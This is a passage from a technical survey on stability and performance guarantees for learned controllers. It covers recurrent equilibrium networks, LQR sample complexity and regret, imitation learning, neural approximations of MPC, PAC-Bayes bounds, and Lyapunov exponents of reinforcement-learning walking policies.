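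RENs that are stable individually can destabilise each other once they exchange signals. The design therefore gives each one a gain limit, calculated from the strength of its connections, so that together they stay within a prescribed total gain. When a unit joins or leaves, only the units whose connections have changed need to recalculate their limits, and none has to retrain. A second small network multiplies the size of each correction by a number between −1 and 1. This number can depend on the voltages in any way, because it never enlarges the correction.

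Training covered several load changes and grid layouts, including units that might join later. The table gives the change in voltage error over the 0.4 seconds after each event, compared with the conventional controllers alone.

| Event | Peak voltage deviation | Integrated squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth unit joins | −60.1% | −15.3% |
| Load rises | −59.1% | −76.1% |
| Third unit leaves | −56.4% | −72.4% |

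If the whole voltage error had shrunk by 60% when the sixth unit joined, the squared error would have fallen by 84%. It fell by only 15%, so the deviation was probably smaller but lasted longer. The comparison measures what the added networks contribute, but it doesn't show whether they outperform a conventional controller tuned for the same objective, because the simulation did not include one.

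The networks use a linear model of the grid, but the simulated grid is nonlinear. Saccani and colleagues calculate that the product of gains round the loop is at most 0.0085, far below the limit of 1. (They give the networks' total gain as 25 in one place and 10 in another. The 0.0085 figure matches 25, but the product is well below 1 with either value.) These gains are valid only while every voltage is within 10 volts of its target. They confirmed that the voltages stayed within this range in the trajectories they simulated, but did not prove it for others.

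### A quadrotor with a neural addition

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) applies the same construction to a fast quadrotor. A geometric base controller computes the thrust and tilt needed to follow a path, and a REN with 32 internal states and 256 neurons adds a correction to the commanded acceleration. The REN's inputs are the prediction error and the upcoming part of the path. The path does not depend on the quadrotor's state, so feeding it to the REN does not create a feedback loop.

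They trained the REN in simulation on 100,000 looping paths, with random forces of up to 20 newtons. They compared the result with the base controller alone and with nonlinear model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The table gives the position error in metres, with the share of crashes in brackets. The last three rows are averages over 30 paths, excluding crashes.

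| Simulated test | Base controller | Predictive control | Base with REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop within the motors' limits | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Horizontal loop beyond the limits | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Vertical loop beyond the limits | 5.47 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Figure of eight beyond the limits | 2.04 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Motors 30% slower | 0.49 (0%) | 0.42 (0%) | 0.44 (0%) |
| Mass 30% higher | 0.89 (7%) | 0.78 (10%) | 0.62 (0%) |
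| Sideways force of 15 N | 0.65 (7%) | 0.71 (27%) | 0.34 (3%) |

On three paths that no drone of this kind could follow exactly, the REN cut the base controller's error by at least 40%, though predictive control was still better on two of them. The REN's clearest advantage was under strong disturbances, such as a force of 15 newtons, about twice the weight of the 0.72-kilogram drone. Part of the gain may come from the prediction error, which gives the controller an estimate of the disturbance force. The base controller has no such estimate, so the comparison does not separate the estimate's contribution from the network's.

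The controller with the REN takes 0.58 milliseconds per step on one processor core, compared with about 3 milliseconds for predictive control and under 0.025 milliseconds for the base controller. Pries and Ryll also flew a real quadrotor along a racing path in strong wind. The controller with the REN, which they had not adjusted after training in simulation, stayed closer to the path than either alternative.

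The stability proof assumes that the base controller stabilises the drone. Under the sideways force, the base controller alone crashed in 7% of runs, so the assumption fails there and the one crash in 30 does not contradict the proof. The proof also assumes an exact model. With the wrong mass, the prediction error depends on the drone's own inputs, and the guarantee then needs a limit on the REN's gain. Pries and Ryll state this requirement but do not calculate the limit for their drone. The low crash rates are therefore good experimental evidence of robustness, but the theorem does not explain them.

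### Choosing between the two mechanisms

| | Sector inequalities and an LMI | Stable for every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the proof | After training, for one controller | Before training, for the whole family |
| Knowledge of the plant | Linear, with known matrices | A model that predicts the next state, which may be nonlinear |
| Stability before learning | Not needed in principle, but sectors containing zero require a stabilising linear term | Required |
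| Effect of model error | Slack in the inequality absorbs small errors; larger ones need a constraint of their own | The gain of M must stay below a limit |
| Controllers lost | Stable ones that fail the test | With an exact model, only those that the chosen networks cannot represent |
| Proved cost | An upper bound | None |

The slack in an LMI can be easy to read off. In the loop x(k+1) = a·x(k) + 0.4φ(x(k)), V = x² decreases for every φ in the sector as long as a lies between −1 and 0.6. If a designer assumes that a is 0.5, the true value can therefore be up to 0.1 higher before the guarantee fails. With internal model control, the same error of 0.1 leaves the plant stable but limits the gain allowed in the learned part, so a poor model reduces performance before it causes instability.

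For a nonlinear plant that already has a good conventional controller, building stability into the network is usually more practical because it places no condition on the training run. An LMI suits a linear plant and a modest network, especially when a proved figure for the control cost is needed. If the plant is unstable and its motors are limited, both methods still require a proof about the base controller, and only a regional guarantee is possible.

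The Lyapunov certificates for disturbed plants in the previous section can fill that gap if the designer caps the learned input and treats it as a disturbance. For policy A, a cap of 0.25 keeps every state that starts within 1.5 of the target inside that range, regardless of what the network outputs or how wrong its model is. The state converges to the target only if the learned input also decays to zero, which requires a stable network and an accurate enough model.

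## Performance bounds for controllers learned from finite data

Most of the proofs so far establish stability, and the few that also bound the cost assume the plant equations are known. When the plant is known only through N measurements, the learned controller is usually somewhat worse than the best one, and learning theorists try to bound the difference as a function of N. Their sharpest bounds are for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which served earlier as a safe core for neural controllers.

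### The best controller for a known linear plant

Let the plant be x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with stage cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The lowest possible total cost from x is a quadratic function xᵀPx. Putting this function into Bellman's equation leaves a quadratic in u to minimise, and its minimum is at u = K*x with

K* = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

Substituting this input back gives an equation for P alone, the Riccati equation:

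P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

For the plant x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) with cost x² + u², the Riccati equation reduces to p² − 2.25p − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is 2.630. The lowest total cost from x = 1 is therefore 2.630. The optimal gain is −1.087, which multiplies the state by 0.413 at each step.

Completing the square gives the exact cost of any other stabilising gain K:

cost = 2.630·x(0)² + 3.630·(K − K*)²·(sum of all x(k)²).

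This formula is the main reason the results for LQR are so sharp. The cost has zero gradient at K*, so a small error in the gain raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the error. If noise of variance 1 disturbs the plant at every step, the costs from x = 1 are also the average costs per step.

### How fast the model improves

Least squares, the usual way to estimate A and B, chooses the matrices that best predict each recorded state from the previous state and input. For the scalar plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + noise with |a| < 1, the standard error of the estimate of a after T steps is approximately √((1 − a²)/T). With 1,000 steps, it is 0.030 for a = 0.3 and 0.014 for a = 0.9. The slower plant is easier to learn because its state becomes larger relative to the noise.

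Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, survey the general case. They assume that the learner measures the whole state, that independent Gaussian noise disturbs every state directly, that the inputs are random, and that no eigenvalue of A lies outside the unit circle. To reach an error of ε with high probability, least squares then needs a number of steps proportional to

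(number of states + number of inputs)/(ε² × signal-to-noise ratio),

up to logarithmic factors and after a minimum "burn-in" time. The error thus falls as 1/√T. Lower bounds show that no other method can improve on this rate.

These formulas explain which plants are easy to learn, but an engineer cannot use them to decide when to stop collecting data, because they depend on properties of the unknown plant and their constants are large. A confidence region computed from the recorded data is more practical, since it requires only a bound on the noise.

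### Using the estimate as if it were true

The simplest design puts the estimated A and B into the Riccati equation and ignores their error. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Here is its effect on the scalar plant, whose true coefficient is 1.5:

| Coefficient used in the design | Gain | Cost from x = 1 | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.087 | 2.630 | 0 |
| 1.45 | −1.036 | 2.642 | 0.012 |
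| 1.4 | −0.986 | 2.681 | 0.050 |
| 1.3 | −0.888 | 2.860 | 0.230 |
| 1.1 | −0.703 | 4.090 | 1.460 |
| 0.8 | −0.462 | infinite | infinite |

Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the excess. This rule does not hold for large errors, and the design no longer stabilises the real plant when the coefficient is below about 0.85.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove the quadratic rule for linear plants in general. Since the model error falls as 1/√N, the excess cost falls as 1/N, and ten times the data buys a tenfold reduction. Their theorem is deterministic once a bound on the model error is given, and its constants are explicit:

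excess ≤ 200·σ²·d·Γ⁹·τ²/(1 − γ²)·f².

Here σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs, and Γ is one plus the largest norm among A, B, P and K*. The term f is a bound on the error in P that is at least as large as the model error. The numbers τ and γ describe how quickly the optimal loop settles. The theorem applies only when the right-hand side is below σ².

For the scalar plant with unit noise, the bound is about 26 million times f², so p has to be accurate to 0.0002. Designing for 1.4 gives an error of 0.25 in p, more than a thousand times the permitted error, but raises the cost by only 2%. Mania and colleagues chose a compact formula over a tight one, and their result is best read as a proof of the rate.

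They compare certainty equivalence with an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which allows for the model error explicitly. For the scalar plant, the robust guarantee holds for coefficient errors up to 0.056, but its bound on the excess shrinks only in proportion to the error. Robust design is safer with little data, and certainty equivalence is better with plenty. Nobody knows whether the slower rate is inherent to robust design or a better proof could improve it.

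### The price of learning during operation

The results so far assume that the learner collects data first, and they don't count the cost incurred while doing so. If the learner has to control the plant while learning, researchers measure its regret, which is the total cost over T steps minus the cost that the optimal controller would have incurred. For LQR with n states and m inputs, the best achievable regret is proportional to √(n·m²·T), with upper and lower bounds that match in n, m and T.

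A learner that always applies its best current gain can stop learning. With u = −1.087x, for example, the plants x(k+1) = 1.5x + u and x(k+1) = 1.609x + 1.1u both give x(k+1) = 0.413x, so no amount of data can distinguish them, although the second plant has a different optimal gain of −1.112. The learner has to add random inputs to tell them apart, and these inputs worsen control performance.

The rate comes from balancing two sources of regret. If the random input at step t has size t^(−α), it adds about T^(1−2α) to the regret over T steps. The model error falls as t^(α−1/2), and because the regret it causes at each step is quadratic in the error, it adds about T^(2α). The two terms are equal at α = 1/4, where each is about √T. If the learner already knows B, it can estimate A from ordinary operation, and the regret can be as low as log T.

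A regret of √T averages to an excess of 1/√T per step, which shrinks more slowly than the 1/N that a learner can achieve by experimenting beforehand. The upper bound holds with high probability over the noise and the learner's random inputs. The lower bound applies to the worst plant in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the true one. The constants in both bounds depend on P, which the learner does not know, and the bounds still differ widely in that dependence.

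### Gradient descent on the gain

Policy-gradient methods adjust K directly to lower the cost, without using a model. This looks risky because the cost is not convex in K. For the two-state plant x(k+1) = u(k), the gain with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) brings every state to zero in two steps, and so does the gain with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Their average has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so a straight line between two stabilizing gains can pass through unstable ones.

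Fazel and colleagues proved that gradient descent nevertheless reaches the optimum. As the survey by Tsiamis and colleagues explains, the LQR cost J satisfies

J(K) − J(K*) ≤ λ·‖∇J(K)‖²

for some constant λ that depends on the plant. The gradient can therefore vanish only at the global minimum. A sufficiently small step of size α also lowers J by at least (α/2)·‖∇J‖², so it multiplies the remaining excess by at most 1 − α/(2λ). The number of steps needed for accuracy ε then grows only as log(1/ε).

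The proof assumes exact gradients and a starting gain that already stabilises the plant, because the cost is infinite and has no gradient at gains that don't. Later methods remove the second assumption with a more elaborate schedule. Versions that estimate the gradient from trials also converge, but they need more data. Tu and Recht compared policy gradient with certainty equivalence on a simplified LQR problem with no penalty on the input, and found that the standard policy-gradient method needed more samples by a factor polynomial in the dimension.

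### Linear plants that are hard to learn

The rates above omit constants that depend on the plant, and these can be very large. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) prove that for some classes of plants the number of samples needed to find any stabilising gain grows exponentially with the number of states. These plants have few inputs and many states, so the input reaches some states only through a chain of others.

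A small construction shows how this happens. Let the input set the last of n states, let each state pass half its value to the one before it, and let the first state follow

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) ± ½x₂(k) + noise,

with an unknown sign. No fixed gain stabilises the plant for both signs, so the learner has to find out which is correct. An input of size 1 moves x₁ by only 2^(−(n−1)), and seeing this through noise of size 1 takes on the order of 4^(n−1) measurements. That is about 260,000 for ten states and 275 billion for twenty. The noise has to act on x₁ alone for this to work. If it also disturbed x₂, the disturbance itself would reveal the sign within a few dozen steps.

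The same paper gives a matching upper bound. If the couplings in the chain stay above a fixed size, the difficulty is at most exponential in the controllability index, the number of steps an input needs to influence every state. A plant with hundreds of states can therefore be easy if it has enough inputs. For chains of integrators, where each state accumulates the next, P and the factor in front of √T in the regret also grow exponentially with the chain's length.

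*Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) had earlier shown that some classes of plants have matrices that are exponentially hard to identify. But identifying a plant and controlling it can differ in difficulty. If a plant already settles by itself, zero input stabilises it, and a coefficient that would take a million samples to estimate may not matter.

### Nonlinear plants with local linear models

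A nonlinear plant has no Riccati equation, and learning its equations everywhere takes data exponential in the number of states. Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization*, avoid this by learning the plant only along the current trajectory. Their policy consists of a planned input sequence and a feedback gain for each time step. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

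1. Run the plant many times from the same start, with small random changes to the planned inputs.
2. Fit a linear model to the resulting deviations at each time step.
3. Use these models to compute the gradient of the cost, and move the planned inputs a small step downhill.
4. Fit new linear models around the new trajectory and compute new gains from them.

The proof depends on the stabilising gains. Without feedback, the effect of a small change in input to an unstable plant grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, and the gradient and the error of the linear models can grow with it. The gains keep the number of trials needed polynomial in the accuracy and in the plant's parameters.

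The method reaches a plan whose cost is nearly optimal for the linear model around the plan's own trajectory, which is a much weaker guarantee than global optimality. Consider a one-step problem in which the input u produces the final state 1 − u², at a cost of (1 − u²)² + 0.1u². At u = 0 the slope of the final state is zero, so in the linear model no input changes the final state, and u = 0 is optimal at a cost of 1. In the true system, u = 1 costs only 0.1, and u = 0 is a local maximum. Gradient steps from nearby points would move away from u = 0, but it still meets the criterion. For certain classes of plants, earlier work shows that every plan meeting the criterion still converges exponentially to the target.

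All runs start from the same state, and the only noise is in the measurements, so the guarantee does not cover other starting states or disturbances such as gusts. In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, the feedback gains improved performance over plain gradient steps.

### Imitating an expert

Imitation learning avoids the search for a good policy because the demonstrations already contain one. But a small error can move the system to a state the expert never visited, where the learner errs more, so the errors compound.

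Whether a learned controller's errors accumulate depends on the states at which they are small. Suppose a learner copies the optimal controller of the scalar plant with an error of at most ε at every state. The loop is then x(k+1) = 0.413x(k) plus an error of at most ε, and the state ends up within 1.7ε of the target and stays there however long the loop runs.

*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) extends this reasoning to nonlinear plants. The method limits the slope of the learned policy, so that a small error at the demonstrated states implies a small error between them. The paper derives stability, and a bound on the extra discounted cost from the worst starting state in a ball, from a bound on the error over the whole ball. These guarantees require an optimal expert and demonstrations that start at random points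 throughout the ball. The constants include the plant's sensitivity and rate of convergence, which a learner working only from demonstrations does not know.

The experiments also suggest that a lower slope limit makes the policy less sensitive to false measurements but worse in normal operation. For an unstable plant, however, a lower limit can increase the effect of false measurements. On the scalar plant, measurement errors of size δ can push the state up to 1.85δ from the target with the optimal gain, but up to 2.67δ with the weaker gain −0.8, because weaker feedback corrects deviations more slowly.

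When demonstrations cover only the expert's usual path, small errors can grow exponentially under the learned controller. Suppose a plant has a coordinate y with y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + v(k), and the expert always chooses v = 0. If every demonstration starts at y = 0, then y never changes, and a learner that outputs v = y fits the data perfectly. But if the learner starts at y = 0.001, y grows by half at every step and passes 1 after 18 steps, even though the plant is stable with v = 0.

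*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) proves that learners in general face this danger, by constructing problems of this stable kind in which the error still grows exponentially with the length of the task. The danger is smaller when the set of actions is finite, because the learner can then reproduce the expert's choice exactly, whereas a continuous action is almost always slightly off.

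*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this result to mean that changing the learning procedure alone cannot help. It instead studies changes to the set-up, in which the policy commits to several inputs before observing the state again, or the expert's runs include deliberate disturbances. In the example with y, one disturbed run would show the learner that v stays at zero even when y is nonzero. Simchowitz and colleagues have preliminary evidence that more complex policies may also avoid the problem. They agree that demonstrations with good coverage prevent the exponential growth, even on unstable plants.

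### A network in place of an optimiser

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of inputs by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. This works well but can be too slow for a small processor, so engineers train networks to imitate it. MPC serves as an expert that can demonstrate which input to apply in any state they choose.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance on the input. They first choose the largest error ε that they will permit and design an MPC that tolerates it. Then they train the network so that its error stays below ε. If the error is at most e at the training states, and the slopes of the MPC law and the network are at most L₁ and L₂, then

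error at x ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂)·(distance from x to the nearest training state).

Their main example is a chemical reactor with four states. They permitted an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, and planned for e = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5. Every state then has to lie within 0.006 of a training state, which required solving the MPC problem 6,417,883 times. In simulation the largest error was 0.00086, almost sixty times smaller than permitted, and the network was about 35 times faster than the MPC.

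The number of training states grows exponentially with the dimension, so a six-state plant at the same spacing would need about 16 billion. Tolerating the network's error also narrows the range of states the controller can use. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, allowing for the permitted error over a 30-step planning horizon reduced the usable range of altitude by 31% and of speed by 37%.

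"Certified" is a little too strong for these examples. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L₁ from finite differences at 10,000 states, so they would miss a steeper stretch between those states. However, the trained network's error at the training states was only 0.0014, so the bound of 0.05 would still hold if L₁ were up to 45% above the estimate. The theorem also requires the nearest training state to lie in the same smooth piece of the MPC law, which close spacing alone does not ensure. Under these conditions, constraint satisfaction and stability carry over to the network with probability one. The theorem does not bound how much the network's errors add to the cost.

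### PAC-Bayes bounds for stable neural controllers

A trained controller may also have adapted to the particular disturbances in its training data. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, bound its average cost under new disturbances. They use networks that are stable for every setting of the weights, such as the RENs of the previous section, and assume that the plant's equations are known. Only the distribution of the disturbances is unknown, and the learner has S recorded sequences drawn from it.

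The method requires a prior, a distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior, which favours weights with a low cost on the data. The engineer draws one controller θ from the posterior. After rescaling the cost to lie between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ training cost + (1/λ)·[ln(posterior(θ)/prior(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λ/(8S).

The logarithm of the ratio penalises a controller that the data made much more likely. The number λ sets the balance, and Boroujeni and colleagues recommend λ = √(8S·ln(1/δ)). The probability is over both the recorded disturbances and the random draw of the controller.

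They tested this on two robots that have to pass through a narrow gap without colliding. The networks had about 900 parameters, the only disturbance was in the starting state, and S was 32. Among state-space networks, another stable family, the controller trained only to minimize training cost had a test cost of 0.090 and collided in 4.6% of test runs. Controllers drawn from a posterior had a test cost of 0.076 and collided in 0.75%. The posterior therefore produced better controllers, regardless of how useful the bound is.

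The direct bound was above 1 for every S up to 128, so it was uninformative, because the cost cannot exceed 1. Boroujeni and colleagues then used part of the data to learn a better prior and the rest to compute the bound, which brought the bound below 1 even for S = 4. It was still far above the test costs of 0.07 to 0.09. With the recommended λ, the terms that do not depend on the controller sum to √(ln(1/δ)/(2S)), which at 90% confidence is 0.54 for S = 4 and 0.19 for S = 32.

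Testing the controller on new data, if available, can give a tighter bound. For a fixed controller and 500 new disturbance sequences, the number in their test set, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.05, from the same expression with S = 500. A test cost of 0.076 then implies a true cost below about 0.13 with 90% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when every recorded sequence is needed for training.

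The bound that Boroujeni and colleagues computed holds for controllers drawn from the exact optimal posterior, but in the robot experiment they could only sample from an approximation to it.

### Which bounds an engineer can compute

| Result | What it covers | Where chance enters | Constants in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares model | Every plant in a class | Noise and random inputs | Depend on the unknown plant; a confidence region from the data needs only a noise bound |
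| Certainty equivalence | Every estimate within a given error | Only in the estimate; the cost is an average over noise | Explicit but extremely loose |
| Regret | Upper bound for each plant, lower bound for the worst one nearby | Noise and the learner's random inputs | Depend on the unknown plant |
| Exact policy gradient | Every stabilising starting gain | Nowhere | Depend on the plant |
| Local linear models | One starting state | Measurement noise and random inputs | Depend on the unknown plant |
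| Imitation with limited slope | The worst start in a ball | Sampled demonstrations | Need the plant's sensitivity and convergence rate |
| Approximate MPC | Every sufficiently covered state | Noise, with probability one | Computable, with one slope estimated |
| PAC-Bayes | The average over disturbances | Recorded disturbances and the draw of the controller | Computable but loose |

The two methods that produced usable numbers for a neural controller both start from known plant equations.

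## How far a learned agent's performance departs from its linear model

Policies A and B had the same linearised model but very different regions of attraction. Costs can differ too, and when the plant's equations are known, one can sometimes calculate exactly how much of the cost a linear model fails to capture. For one small plant, Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a neural network does better than every linear controller that respects the motor's limit.

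### A network that beats every linear controller

The plant is the one that policy A controls, x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) with |u| at most 1. The initial state x(0) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the cost is the average over x(0) of the sum of γ^k·x(k)². The linear controllers may have memory of any finite size, but their commands must never exceed the limit on |u|. Each has a cost of at least 1/3 + γ/12, while a network with two ReLU neurons has a cost of 1/3 + γ/36.

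The proof needs only the first step. No controller can change x(0)², whose average is 1/3. A linear controller's memory starts at a fixed value and so contains nothing about x(0), which means that its first input has the form u(0) = κx(0) + d. This stays within the limit for every start only if |κ| + |d| ≤ 1. The average of x(1)² is then

(1.5 + κ)²/3 + d²,

which is smallest at κ = −1 and d = 0, where it equals 1/12. Later costs cannot be negative, so the lower bound follows.

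The network is u = −sat(1.5x), which is policy A. It brings any state that starts within 2/3 of the target to zero in one step. From farther away, the first step leaves |x(1)| = 1.5|x(0)| − 1, which is at most 1/2, and the second step brings the state to zero. The average of x(1)² is 1/36, and later steps add no cost. The part of the cost that a controller can influence is therefore at least three times as large for a linear controller as for the network.

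Charging for effort narrows the advantage. With a stage cost of x² + ru², the proof still favours the network as long as

r < 8γ/(32 + 9γ),

which is about 0.195 for γ = 1. For larger r the two bounds no longer settle the matter. At r = 1 and γ = 1, the plain linear controller u = −x costs 0.889 and the network costs 0.979, because the network pushes harder than is worthwhile. Clipping the gentler gain −1.087, the optimum for r = 1 without a motor limit, costs 0.877 and is narrowly better than both.

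The theorem compares a controller that saturates with linear controllers that never reach the limit, so it is not evidence for learning. Calafiore and El Ghaoui wrote the network's weights by hand, and the result is a linear gain followed by a limiter. Setting the gain to −1.5 and letting the motor saturate would give the same cost without a network. The linear controllers have a higher cost because they must avoid the limit from every start, including the rare ones near ±1, which forces the gain down to −1 everywhere. Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that their networks cannot be proved better than the best nonlinear feedback from the same measurement, since the networks are themselves feedback of that kind.

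In their two-state example, the same comparison gives a larger difference. A clipped LQR controller has an average cost of about 1.36 over 200,000 sampled starts. The best never-saturating gain that a dense search found has a cost of 3.35.

### The gap grows with distance

Policy A also shows how the real cost departs from the linear prediction. Its linearised model has eigenvalue 0, so it predicts that the state reaches zero in one step and that the total cost is x(0)² from any initial state x(0). The table gives the real cost for γ = 1, with no penalty on control effort.

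| Start | Cost in the linear model | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.68 |
| 1.9 | 3.61 | 17.5 |
| 2.1 | 4.41 | infinite |

The linear model's prediction is exact up to 2/3, tolerable at 1 and useless near 2, but the eigenvalue does not indicate where it becomes inaccurate. Trained policies behave similarly. In the 94 loops that Tariq and colleagues evaluated, no eigenvalue exceeded 0.873 in absolute value, so every linear model predicted quick convergence, even where the region it could support was tiny.

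### A walking robot that looks linear

Most learned agents are too complicated for such calculations, but one can instead fit a linear model to their observed behaviour. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification*, did this for Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning makes Cassie walk, following commands for forward speed, sideways speed, height and turning rate. Li and colleagues treated the robot and its network as a single system, with the commands as input and the measured values as output.

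They varied the commands in random steps, in ramps and in waves of rising frequency, and fitted a linear model with three poles to each response. (Poles are the eigenvalues of a continuous-time model.) All the data came from a simulator, a different one from the simulator used in training, because random commands could have damaged the real robot. The fit is

100%·(1 − ‖measured − predicted‖/‖measured − average‖),

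so always guessing the average scores zero. These are the results for one of their two well-trained networks. The last column, calculated from the published models, shows where the output settles if the command stays constant.

| Quantity | Fit | Fit after removing oscillations above 5 Hz | Settled output per unit of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 79.7% | – | 1.05 |
| Sideways speed | 55.9% | 83.0% | 0.61 |
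| Height | 85.7% | – | 0.98 |
| Turning rate | 65.6% | 81.8% | 0.92 |

The filter mainly removes the body's sway from foot to foot. All the poles were stable for both networks, although the fitting procedure allowed unstable ones. A stable model can still track commands poorly, and the one for sideways speed settles at 61% of the commanded speed.

The linear model's fit deteriorated for everything except height when commands changed faster than about 0.6 times a second. Li and colleagues connect this with the gait, because each foot steps 1.25 times a second and the robot may be unable to change its speed until it has completed a left and a right step. The channels also interact more than the word "decoupled" in their paper suggests. The fit of the height model fell from 83% to 54% when the forward command varied as well, even counting only the slow part of the signal.

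The short prediction horizon is the weakest point. As described, the model starts from one measurement and predicts the next five samples, or 2.5 milliseconds at 2,000 samples a second. A robot hardly moves in that time. On a signal with nothing above 5 Hz, repeating the last measured value would give a fit of about 92%, so a fit of 83% over that horizon is not impressive. The same figures would be much better evidence if the models in fact ran for longer without correction.

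Li and colleagues put the models to a more practical test by using them in a planner. It planned two seconds ahead and steered the simulated robot past two obstacles and under an arch. The robot had no collisions in five runs and took about 25 seconds, half the time of an earlier system with a different walking controller. They kept an extra margin around the obstacles because they had no proof that covered the mismatch between the linear model and the robot.

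They also raise the possibility that reinforcement learning tends to make a nonlinear plant behave linearly. The linear model fitted worst for a network stopped early in training, but it fitted the same network well after more training. This observation is based on four policies for one robot, and they caution that it may hold only for plants that feedback can make linear.

### What the stable poles imply about falling

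In the fitted model, the effect of a change in command dies out. This is useful for choosing slow, moderate commands, but for three reasons it does not show that Cassie will stay upright.

A linear model cannot represent a fall. In the model, doubling the command doubles the response, however large the command, whereas a real robot commanded to walk at ten times its top speed falls over. The data also describe upright walking, so they cannot show how far the robot can lean before it can no longer recover. The inputs are commands rather than pushes, and a shove against the torso excites joints and springs that a three-pole model leaves out. An unstable motion that does not show in the four outputs would also be missing from the fitted poles.

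The outputs are also what the policy was trained to track, so one would expect them to look orderly even if the rest of the body moved less predictably. Later studies of simulated walkers followed the whole state and found much less orderly behaviour.

### High reward with sensitive trajectories

Those studies measure Lyapunov exponents. If a loop is run twice from almost the same state and the difference between the runs grows on average like e^(λk) over k steps, λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. For a loop resting at an equilibrium, λ is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue magnitude, so the exponent extends the eigenvalue test to trajectories that keep moving. A loop is chaotic if λ is positive but the state stays bounded. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls 1/λ the Lyapunov time and treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions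 of the state become meaningless.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents on seven simulated tasks with three algorithms: SAC and TD3, which need no model, and Dreamer V3, which learns one. They shifted the state by 0.0001 and tracked the difference for 1,000 steps, rescaling it regularly to keep it small. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the simplest tasks, which were moving a point to a target and balancing a pole on a cart. All three algorithms had positive exponents on all four tasks with a walking or running body. Without control the exponents were zero, so the sensitivity came from the policies.

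An agent could earn high reward even when small errors grew quickly. Dreamer V3 earned 973 points out of 1,000 for keeping a two-legged figure standing, with an exponent of 0.169. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 55 steps of a 1,000-step episode. In another test, when the torso's starting angle was changed by 0.0005 degrees, SAC's walking trajectories separated after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards.

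Chaos by itself need not hurt performance much, though. Policy A can be changed so that a state with |x| ≤ 0.01 moves to 0.01 − 2|x| instead of to 0, with a smooth return to the old policy between 0.01 and 0.02. This changes the input by at most 0.01. The region of attraction is still |x| < 2, in the sense that every trajectory starting there ends up within 0.01 of the target and stays there. But within that distance, small differences double at every step, so the exponent is 0.69 and the resting points are unstable. An analysis based on a linearised model would reject this controller, although for most purposes it works as well as the original.

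In walkers, sensitivity does more harm because some of the trajectories lead to a fall. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, trace the problem to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for walking with a simulated humanoid depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, which leaves the limbs free to do many things. Their remedy is a second round of training with a different reward:

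1. Run the trained policy from 128 starts and keep the trajectory with the highest reward as a reference.
2. At each step, find the point of the reference nearest to the current observation, and take the point after it as the target.
3. Reward the policy for landing close to that target in every observed dimension, and ignore the original reward.

The results for humanoid walking, averaged over starts and three training runs, include two instructive failures. PPO is the other algorithm they tested.

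| Training | Reward out of 1,000 | Exponent | Steps for an error to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 920 | 0.192 | 5 |
| SAC, then second round | 940 | 0.0034 | 294 |
| PPO | 28 | 0.0117 | 85 |
| PPO, then second round | 3.7 | 0.0048 | 208 |

For SAC, the second round reduced the exponents by a factor of 8 to 56 across six tasks, with similar or higher reward. The humanoid trained with PPO never learned to walk, yet its exponents are low because a collapsed humanoid is quite predictable. A small exponent, like a stable eigenvalue, is therefore not a measure of performance. Young and Pugeault report a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms, but their figures for PPO show at most a threefold reduction, and a slight increase on one task.

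The measurements also fall short of the "global stabilisation" in the paper's full title. All the exponents remained positive, and they came from 100 sampled starting states. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that a trajectory starting far from the reference trajectory may not converge to it. Still, the experiment shows that SAC's sensitivity was not necessary for its high reward.

### When the return itself is rough

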